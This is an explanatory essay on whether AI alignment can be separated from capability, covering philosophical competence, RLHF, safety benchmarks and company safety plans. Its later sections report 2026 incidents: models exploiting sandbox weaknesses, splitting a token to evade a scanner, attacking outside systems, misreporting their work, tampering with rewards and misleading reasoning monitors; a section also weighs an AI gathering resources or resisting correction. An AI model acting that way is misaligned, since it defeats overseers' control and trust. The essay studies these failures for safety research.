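Christiano thought zhukeepa's estimate of 100 people was far too low, because an amplified person doesn't need to solve philosophy, only to avoid interrupting everyone else's attempt. He thought more than 1% of people (over 76 million of the roughly 7.6 billion alive in 2018) would choose to leave the world on its present course of deliberation, and that many of them would also prevent nuclear war, which would leave us better off than we are now. He could understand the worry that many people would be hasty and careless, but not that practically everyone would be.

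zhukeepa conceded that giving such power to the 100th-best person would probably be better than the status quo, but thought the 1,000th-best would probably lead the world into a catastrophic epistemic pit. Another commenter thought that how many people could safely be given this power depended on details, such as whether they first heard a five-minute lecture about the danger of fixing values permanently. zhukeepa doubted that this would help much, since people had heard such lectures about superintelligence and kept building it.

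Christiano seems right that leaving a debate open takes much less wisdom than winning it. But his argument requires that someone who has become the most powerful person in history still keep the debate open, and there is no evidence about how many people would.

The discussion also covered whether bad values differ from bad reasoning. One commenter objected that the thought experiment mixed them up, since amplification might improve a decent person's decisions but wouldn't make a selfish person kind. zhukeepa replied that values often come from reasoning. For example, someone may be selfish because they believe everyone else is. They treat people accordingly, and people treat them badly in return, which seems to confirm the belief. Other commenters argued about whether people who accepted slavery had made a moral mistake or had failed to perceive what slaves felt.

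These examples show that poor reasoning can cause bad values, but a cause is different from its effect. The selfish person lacks concern for others because of a false belief about them. We can describe the belief and the lack of concern separately, even if nobody could correct one without the other. So the thought experiment gives us a reason to work on both problems together, but it doesn't show that they are the same problem.

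It is awkward for intent alignment, however, because a very powerful AI that faithfully does what one person wants would in effect press the button for that person. The better the AI serves its operator, the more the result depends on the operator's judgement, and intent alignment doesn't improve that judgement unless the operator wants help with it.

### Could philosophical competence make a system less aligned?

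In December 2025 Wei Dai argued that the two properties might even conflict. Philosophers still disagree about metaethics, the study of what values are and whether moral claims can be true. He concluded that anyone who reasons well about the subject today, including any AI, should be uncertain. On some plausible views, an AI shouldn't simply serve people. If objective moral truths exist, they may require something humans don't want. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach after long reflection, the AI's may differ from ours. An AI that takes these views seriously can't be sure it ought to be aligned with humans.

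Wei Dai thinks that a wise person in this position should gather generally useful resources, avoid anything that might be a moral catastrophe, and work out their values before acting on them. An equally wise AI might do the same on its own behalf. But an AI that gathers resources for purposes it will decide on later is very close to what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

Developers could train this behaviour away, but Wei Dai feared that doing so would also damage the system's philosophy. The system might decide that there are no moral truths because that makes obedience easiest to justify. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. He saw a similar conflict with corrigibility, since a wiser system would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important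 things.

The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. Wei Dai thinks this is true of today's systems and will remain true for the foreseeable future. One reply was that developers could avoid this by having some systems do philosophical research without applying it to themselves, others plan on behalf of people or institutions, and others just follow instructions. The person who suggested this wasn't sure it would remove the conflict. At some point a system has to act on the research, and its designers have to decide how far the research's conclusions may override an instruction.

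Another commenter said that people can be uncertain about the nature of values without being uncertain about which values to hold. This seems the most serious objection. A nurse may have no idea whether moral truths exist and still be firmly committed to her patients. However, Wei Dai could reply that a thoughtful nurse would disobey some orders, and that we would want her to.

A third commenter didn't mind if the first very capable AI systems had moral doubts. They thought an AI that refused a request because it might be morally wrong would be a "huge win", as long as it didn't then take over or erase human values in the name of moral progress. They also thought corrigibility could survive an increase in wisdom if the system valued, for its own sake, a certain relationship with the people it served, because it would get better at maintaining that relationship as it became more competent.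 Such a system would be both wise and safe, but the proposal doesn't include a way to train one.

### Two kinds of philosophical competence

Whether companies will produce philosophical competence without special effort depends partly on the kind of competence. A participant in an online exchange about superintelligence distinguished two kinds. Weak philosophical competence is the ability to reason about complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can test yet. Strong philosophical competence extends this ability to every philosophical question, including those of metaethics, which may have no empirical answers.

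The participant expected weak competence to arrive before strong superintelligence. It would be useful for many tasks, and developers could train for it in artificial settings where they knew the answers and the systems didn't. It would also help people build safe successor systems. Whether a new AI would do something its operators would consider terrible if they were well informed is an empirical question, even if nobody can safely test it. The participant thought that if AI systems stayed aligned until they had weak competence, only a small part of the total risk would remain.

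The other participant pointed out that high-energy physics also fits the definition of weak competence, and a system could be superhuman at physics but still bad at predicting what people would later regret. The reply was that a system that did well in several such fields without training in any of them would probably be good at this sort of reasoning in general.

That may be true, but current systems don't provide much evidence for it yet. In METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Strong competence is an even harder case, because developers have no artificial settings with known answers to moral questions, and customers can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. The manager was delighted with her agent's argument. If companies train on that sort of approval, their agents' philosophy may become more convincing without getting any better.

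One contributor to a related discussion, writing when OpenAI's o1 was the leading model, guessed that an intent-aligned superintelligence would have a 30% to 40% chance of being philosophically competent by default, meaning that it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy. The contributor based this guess partly on Wei Dai's writing and partly on o1's much better performance in subjects with clear right answers.

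### Who is working on it?

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai asked why there was still almost nobody else interested in making AI philosophically competent. He described what four people he knew had told him, mostly in private. One expected the first aligned AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and would leave philosophy to the copies. One had an unpublished solution and was too busy to write it up. One thought about the subject in the background while doing other work. The last agreed that the subject was important and neglected but said they were better suited to intent alignment.

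Each of these is a reasonable choice for one person, but together they leave the work undone. In an interview introduced in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Wei Dai also discussed "illegible problems", his term for crucially important issues that hardly anyone has noticed. There has been some interest since. Carlsmith wrote an essay on the subject, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, because he thought people debating alignment had a nagging sense that the problem is partly philosophical, and perhaps especially ethical.

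The most detailed criticism of Wei Dai's 2023 post came from a reader who cared about the subject but had decided to build a company instead. This reader thought people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking their conclusions against reality. Physicists build particle accelerators to do this, and philosophers might do it by building institutions or persuading people. The reader also thought metaphilosophy was less urgent than regulation and practical safety work, because without them everyone might be dead within a few years.

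Wei Dai asked for examples of people who had resolved philosophical questions by founding companies. He added that extinction wasn't the worst outcome, and that, selfishly, he was somewhat more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by AI that was aligned in a narrow technical sense.

The reader also thought there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Another participant thought this possibility made the work more urgent. If philosophy has right answers, people might eventually leave the search for them to AI systems that are better at it. But if it doesn't, there would be no right answers for a more intelligent system to find, so people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand the questions over.

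## Can research be sorted into safety work and capability work?

A single research project can change both a system's motives and its skill, so dividing problems into safety and capability doesn't always divide the projects. Suppose the office manager compares two summaries of a lease and tells the agent's developers which she prefers. She may reject one because the agent hid bad news to please her, a fault of motive, or because it got the rent wrong, a fault of skill. Developers who train the agent on her choices are working on both kinds of fault.

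Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training of this kind. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as alignment research, and companies later began using it to build chatbots. Some of his critics think it did more for capability than for safety.

### Learning from human feedback

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned to predict text, into InstructGPT. Christiano was a co-author. The team hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

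1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The language model answered new requests, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. In the usual version, it predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

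1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

so a lead of two points means about 88%. The score doesn't record why people preferred A. An answer can earn the same two points by being more honest or by getting the rent right.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

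The smaller model almost certainly knew less than GPT-3, so its advantage probably came from using what it knew to do what people asked. That looks like progress on motive, but doing what people ask also makes a model a much better product.

### Did it speed up AI?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into serious trouble, because people can't always judge an action's consequences and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to weren't interested in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive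 human judgements was impractical. He argued that once somebody had built the simple version, people could study how it failed and try to improve it.

Christiano thought each RLHF project needed its own argument that it addressed an important failure. He did not claim that all progress in RLHF is progress in alignment.

A critic commenting on Christiano's post guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, and gave RLHF most of the credit. The critic also blamed ChatGPT for starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well, that putting the model in a convenient chat window mattered more, and that someone else would have adopted RLHF eventually.

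Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic's figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5% on total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward the arrival of human-level AI by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought it forward by a few days.

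The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious for its hostility to users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, example dialogues are a poorer substitute for RLHF than Christiano thought. But a company with a hostile chatbot has a strong reason to look for a better training method, which suggests that companies would have adopted RLHF without help from safety researchers. If they would have adopted it D months later, the researchers are responsible for at most D months of its commercial effects. The critic thought D might be large, because no capability-focused company except Anthropic had built its own version, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI.

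The objection Christiano found most compelling was that safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He had wanted RLHF to lead to more ambitious methods, but most of these didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected some of them to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

### Three sorting rules

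The simplest rule is to sort projects by the problem they address. RLHF is safety work when it changes what a model is trying to do and capability work when it rewards correct answers, but one training run may do both. Interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model, is also hard to sort, because a researcher may use it to find out whether a model is lying or to find a hidden ability and bring it out. Reliability engineering, which makes an agent perform more consistently, is capability work under this rule, because an agent can have good motives and still lose documents once a month.

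In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) instead sort research by its effects. They argue that intelligence can make a system either safer or more dangerous, so a project that raises a safety score and general capability together may not reduce risk. In their view, safety research should make systems safer than they would have become by default. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on standard tests. They call an unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality".

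Whether RLHF counts as safety work under this rule depends heavily on the choice of test. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. InstructGPT was also more truthful, and those tests showed no gain in capability, so by that measure it counts as safety work. But Hendrycks and Mazeika cite training on people's preferences about everyday tasks as an example of safety work that can raise capability, because users prefer smarter models. They would rather have researchers model lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge.

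For reliability, they count "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Suppose engineers improve the office agent from two nines to three on each step of its work. A test of single steps shows a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, while failures fall by 90%. This looks like excellent safety work with almost no externality. But the agent's chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake rises from

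0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% to 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%,

which is a large gain in capability by any test that uses long tasks.

Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. Important discoveries often turn out to be useful in unexpected places, as when Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all living things. Ngo notes that interpretability can help people both inspect a model's thinking and get more capable behaviour from it. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. He therefore treats alignment and capability mainly as properties of AI systems, and sorts research by its method and outlook.

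One of his criteria is whether researchers study a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, or its average behaviour. The other is whether they try to understand the model's thinking, study its behaviour from the outside, or just try to make it work. Building ever larger models is at the capability end, since it's engineering for better average performance. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent, is at the alignment end. RLHF falls in between. Interpretability is closer to the alignment end, especially when researchers try to work out the mechanisms a model has learned.

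Ngo's table doesn't include reliability engineering. Raising an agent's success rate at office jobs probably belongs with what he calls applications research, which he counts as neither alignment nor capability work. Searching for the one-in-a-million situation where the agent deletes everything is closer to alignment work.

| | By problem | By effect | By method and outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | Both | Depends on whether "capability" includes usefulness | In between |
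| **Interpretability** | Depends on the purpose | Unknown until someone measures it | Closer to alignment |
| **Reliability engineering** | Capability | Safety on short tasks, both on long ones | Depends on how rare the failures are |

None of the rules puts all three projects neatly on one side. Ngo's rule has the advantage that researchers can apply it before they know their results, but it doesn't guarantee harmless work. MIRI kept its agent foundations research secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

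Ngo also gives a practical reason for a separate group of people to work on rare failures. Software security takes different skills from ordinary programming and usually suffers unless it is some team's main priority, so it needs specialists, though ideally all software engineers would build secure programs themselves. This argument applies to rare failures of competence as much as to bad motives, so it doesn't support limiting safety researchers to work on bad motives.

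A reply to Ngo suggests replacing "average" and "worst" with "fragile" and "robust". A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, but if they can't tolerate even one failure, the method has to be robust. By this standard, the same work on file deletion could be in either category, depending on whether the manager has a backup.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

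Sorting research by effect requires a measure of safety that isn't just another measure of capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks provide one. Many of these researchers, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

They started with a matrix B containing each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. Model i's capability score was

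(B · PC₁)ᵢ.

Across the 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. The team then adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team called any correlation below 40% low.

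| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists attempts to make it misbehave | −31.4% |
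| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its better scores on these tests as progress in safety, which the team calls safetywashing. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks with negative correlations, so greater capability doesn't make a model safer in every respect.

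ETHICS and the sycophancy test fit the split fairly well. ETHICS measures what a model knows about morality, which is part of competence, and the sycophancy test measures how it tends to behave. Ren and colleagues noticed this pattern but warned against relying on it without measuring each new benchmark.

Their results for calibration show why. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. Another common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%, because it also penalises uncertainty. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the uncertainty part of the Brier score,

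p × (1 − p),

is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better.

The team concluded that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research, which goes well beyond their evidence. Their two alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people like, so a strong correlation with capability shows that people like competent answers, not that a competent system will have the right motives. The team acknowledges that current alignment benchmarks may miss the cases that matter most for safety.

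### Later tests

Research from 2026 supports the general warning but makes individual correlations look less dependable. Desai, Truong and colleagues ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on a version of BBQ, a test of social bias, followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, yet companies often report no other bias result for a new model. Ren and colleagues had found much the same problem with one part of BBQ.

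Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly about which models were best. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a similar result from the *Safetywashing* data. Of nine benchmarks that had little positive correlation with capability, many barely correlated with one another, except for three jailbreak tests. So safety isn't a single quantity, even when researchers set capability aside.

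In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that whether a safety test appears to measure capability can depend on how it is scored. In one of the tests they studied, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Across 20 models, one standard score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when the team had tested just nine models. One weakness of the standard score is that a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

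It is still unclear whether more capable agents behave worse. In the same study, more capable models were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), but the link weakened when the team added more models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmark developers have reported more misbehaviour or vulnerability to attack in more capable models, but it did not check those reports independently. It also describes agents that recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, a problem that more knowledge would not fix.

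### What a strong correlation means

Ren and colleagues draw two conclusions when a good safety benchmark correlates strongly with capability. First, the property it measures will probably improve as companies build more capable models, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. Second, a project that raises the score may have done so by making the model more capable, which would make it capability work even if it is called safety work. Both conclusions assume that capability mainly drives the score.

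However, a project can improve a property that usually rises with capability without being capability work. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, though it was no larger. TruthfulQA scores mostly rise with capability across different models, but that correlation doesn't explain why InstructGPT improved on GPT-3. It suggests only that later models would have improved anyway.

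Safety scores that rise with capability might not rise enough, or soon enough. A Spearman correlation uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. Suppose ten office agents, from least to most capable, handle 90.0%, 90.1% and so on up to 90.9% of deletions safely. The correlation is 100%, but the best agent still gets about one deletion in eleven wrong, and waiting for more capable agents to solve the problem could take a very long time.

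The correlation between safety scores and capability may also depend on safety researchers' work. If companies give their most capable models the most safety training, safety scores will rise with capability, but they may stop rising if the researchers leave. However, TruthfulQA scores had a 69.7% correlation with capability even among base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants, so safety training is unlikely to be the main explanation for the correlation on that test.

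Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes try to create a strong correlation between a safety property and capability. If a safety technique makes a property improve with scale and companies adopt it widely, safety researchers can work on other problems. RLHF may have done this for instruction following. It had not done so for sycophancy by 2024, since more capable models were more sycophantic both before and after assistant training.

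## How do AI companies divide the work, and who answers for mistakes?

AI companies have to assign people to problems even when the research is hard to classify as safety or capability work. Google DeepMind has been the most explicit about who should handle an aligned system's mistakes. Rohin Shah, who defended separating the two kinds of work in 2018, is the first author of the company's safety plan, which closely follows his earlier reasoning.

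### Google DeepMind's four risks

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind intends to prevent harms big enough to damage humanity as a whole. They sort risks mainly by who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, a user tells the system to do something harmful that its developer doesn't want. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer doesn't want. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

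The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues argue that testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well when there is no adversary, and have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They admit this is partly because "severe" is a high bar. They expect defences built against attackers to stop accidents too. Since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, much of the remedy is to make systems more capable, which many people are already working on.

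They name two settings where a mistake might still be catastrophic. An AI system doing original research could develop a dangerous technology without detecting the danger, and armed forces under competitive pressure could deploy a system despite the risks. In these cases, they suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, running a separate safety check on its actions, or deploying it in stages, as companies have done with self-driving cars.

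This is a more careful version of Shah's old claim that incompetence leads to small problems. A deleted company database can still be important, but it isn't the kind of harm the plan is meant to address.

DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes differs slightly from Christiano's distinction between motive and competence, because it depends on what the system "knows". Shah and colleagues use that word very broadly, to cover any reason for the system's behaviour that is present in the system or its training, even if the system could never state it. Their example of a true mistake is a system that tells a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. A loan program that has learned a bias against a minority counts as misaligned, even if it has no goal of discriminating.

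Under this definition, the agent that deleted the office manager's leases made a mistake if nothing available to it showed that the folder mattered. But if training had taught it that old files are rubbish, the cause was inside the system, so the agent was misaligned in DeepMind's sense but still aligned in Christiano's. DeepMind's alignment researchers have therefore taken on some problems that the split would leave to capability work.

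### Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic sorted its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods of training systems to be more helpful, honest, harmless and reliable. "Alignment science" tries to find out whether those methods have worked, for instance by looking inside a model. Anthropic compared the two alignment groups to a blue team, which builds defences, and a red team, which attacks them.

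This map therefore puts reliability under alignment, whereas Christiano's would have put it under competence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is broader still. It lists security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and describes alignment as ensuring that models "do not autonomously cause harm" and consistently follow the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Taken literally, that description covers the lost leases, because the agent deleted them on its own initiative.

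OpenAI once came much closer to separating safety from capability work. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. A separate team gives a problem its own staff and budget, but the rest of the company can still leave the team short of both.

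In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI described safety as five layers: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. It called value alignment, which concerns what an AI fundamentally cares about, the most important long-term question for superintelligence. This roughly matches Christiano's order of priority, but OpenAI counts reliability as part of safety work instead of leaving it to others.

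Safety is now also a condition for moving a model from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A reviewer who has to decide whether an agent is fit for release can't easily treat the agent's bad judgement as another team's problem.

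### What the 2026 incidents changed

In 2026, several incidents in which agents got past or out of their test environments pushed the companies further in this direction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for days. OpenAI's staff told it to post some results only to Slack, but the instructions for its benchmark called for posting them publicly on GitHub. So the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

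OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model further. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

The further training is especially relevant to the split because it improved the model's conduct by improving a skill, memory. OpenAI had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained this model to remember them, the model "remained aligned through longer rollouts", meaning longer runs of work. Some of what looked like disregard for the user was probably forgetfulness.

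Forgetfulness doesn't explain every case. When a scanner blocked the same model from using a login token, the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI tightened its research environments in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to that attack and to the hacking skill of the company's forthcoming Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring. Classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If a critical alert reaches staff and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI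 expects them to pause the work. The system adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors.

By late September, OpenAI was arguing that no company should continue a large reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the "safety case" as the ideal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written such cases.

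The first guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training data, avoid rewarding cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can stop a run automatically.

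The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The dishonesty is hard to explain by lack of skill. The failure to ask could come from poor judgement, but OpenAI didn't need to determine whether it did before deciding not to sell the model.

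### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

When Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations during evaluations, it thought the cases were closer to operational failures. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they seemed to believe it. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed weak operational security but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence it would rather not accept, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

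Anthropic then published a longer assessment, for which it reran the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. This is close to the test needed to distinguish a false belief from a bad motive. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

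The Opus 4.7 case looks more like a well-meaning but reckless mistake, and the Mythos 5 case looks worse. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said.

Motivated reasoning is also hard to classify as either a safety or a capability problem. A false belief normally counts as a failure of competence. But if a model holds the belief because its goal of finishing the task has distorted its judgement, better reasoning might just produce better excuses. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to read it as real, so the model was able to judge it correctly.

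Anthropic traces part of the trouble to its own training environments, the artificial tasks on which it rewards a model. By spring 2026 it was producing these faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating. To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same tests.

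This strongly supports the idea that careless engineering can give a system bad motives. The people who write and check training tasks are best placed to prevent that, and many of them would describe their job as capability work. Anthropic has asked its reinforcement learning and alignment teams to fix the environments together.

The company had already moved staff across such boundaries. The drive began in April, before anyone had found the break-ins. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning for safeguards and security. Product teams stopped building most new features. The moves were temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer.

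### Do the new measures depend on motive?

Many of the companies' new measures would help whether a system had bad motives or was merely wrong. A model can't attack a stranger's server from an evaluation with no internet connection, whatever its reason for trying. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access, and says it relies more on containment and monitoring during training because it is less sure of a model's alignment at that stage.

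Other measures help with one kind of failure more than the other.

| Measure | If the system is mistaken | If the system has the wrong aim |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the internet | Prevents outside damage | Prevents it until the system finds a gap |
| Stating in the prompt what is off limits | Corrects a wrong assumption | Helps only if the system still cares about instructions |
| Monitoring the system's reasoning | May fail if the monitor accepts the mistake | May fail if the system hides its aim |
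| Removing training tasks that reward cheating | Does little about ignorance | Removes one cause |
| Training the system to remember instructions | Removes one cause | Does little |

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how a well-intentioned model behaves. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network and the model can get online, the old wording is false, and a model that trusts it may conclude that whatever it can reach must be simulated. The new wording still holds in that case.

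A model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that check it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. They would have missed it whether or not Mythos 5 was sincere. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

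DeepMind argues that defences against an adversary will also stop accidents. This holds if the defences are actually built, because containment strong enough to hold an agent that wants to escape will also hold one that would get out by accident. But a company may not build them if it thinks its agent is well-meaning. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and somebody else got that configuration wrong.

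A persistent agent can also find weaknesses without meaning any harm. Suppose each new thing an agent tries has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past a barrier. After n independent attempts, the chance that it has got through is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

If each attempt to get past a defence has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of success, an agent that gives up after ten attempts gets through about 0.1% of the time, while one that makes 10,000 attempts gets through about 63% of the time. OpenAI's long-running model reached GitHub because it was persistent, and it was at least partly trying to follow instructions. Customers want that persistence in an agent that works for days. Capability work can therefore turn a small misunderstanding into what looks like an attack, and safety engineers can no longer assume that only a misaligned system will test their defences.

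### Safety without motives

Other people who study failures start from the harm and then ask what caused it. Christiano himself co-wrote an influential example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, and four colleagues. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poorly designed AI systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or hide a mess to earn its reward. The robot might also put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean, or use methods in a factory that were safe only in an office.

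Hiding the mess is a failure of motive and the mop is mostly a failure of knowledge, but the paper treats both as accidents because the designers intended neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, similarly groups reliability problems and loss of control under "malfunctions", separate from malicious use and from risks to society as a whole.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that debates about AI ethics and policy too often assume that AI systems work. Their list of failures includes tasks that no system could do, bad design, breakdowns after deployment, and false claims about what a system can do. When a program is sold to do something impossible, its motives can't explain its failure, and the fault lies with whoever decided to build, sell or buy it.

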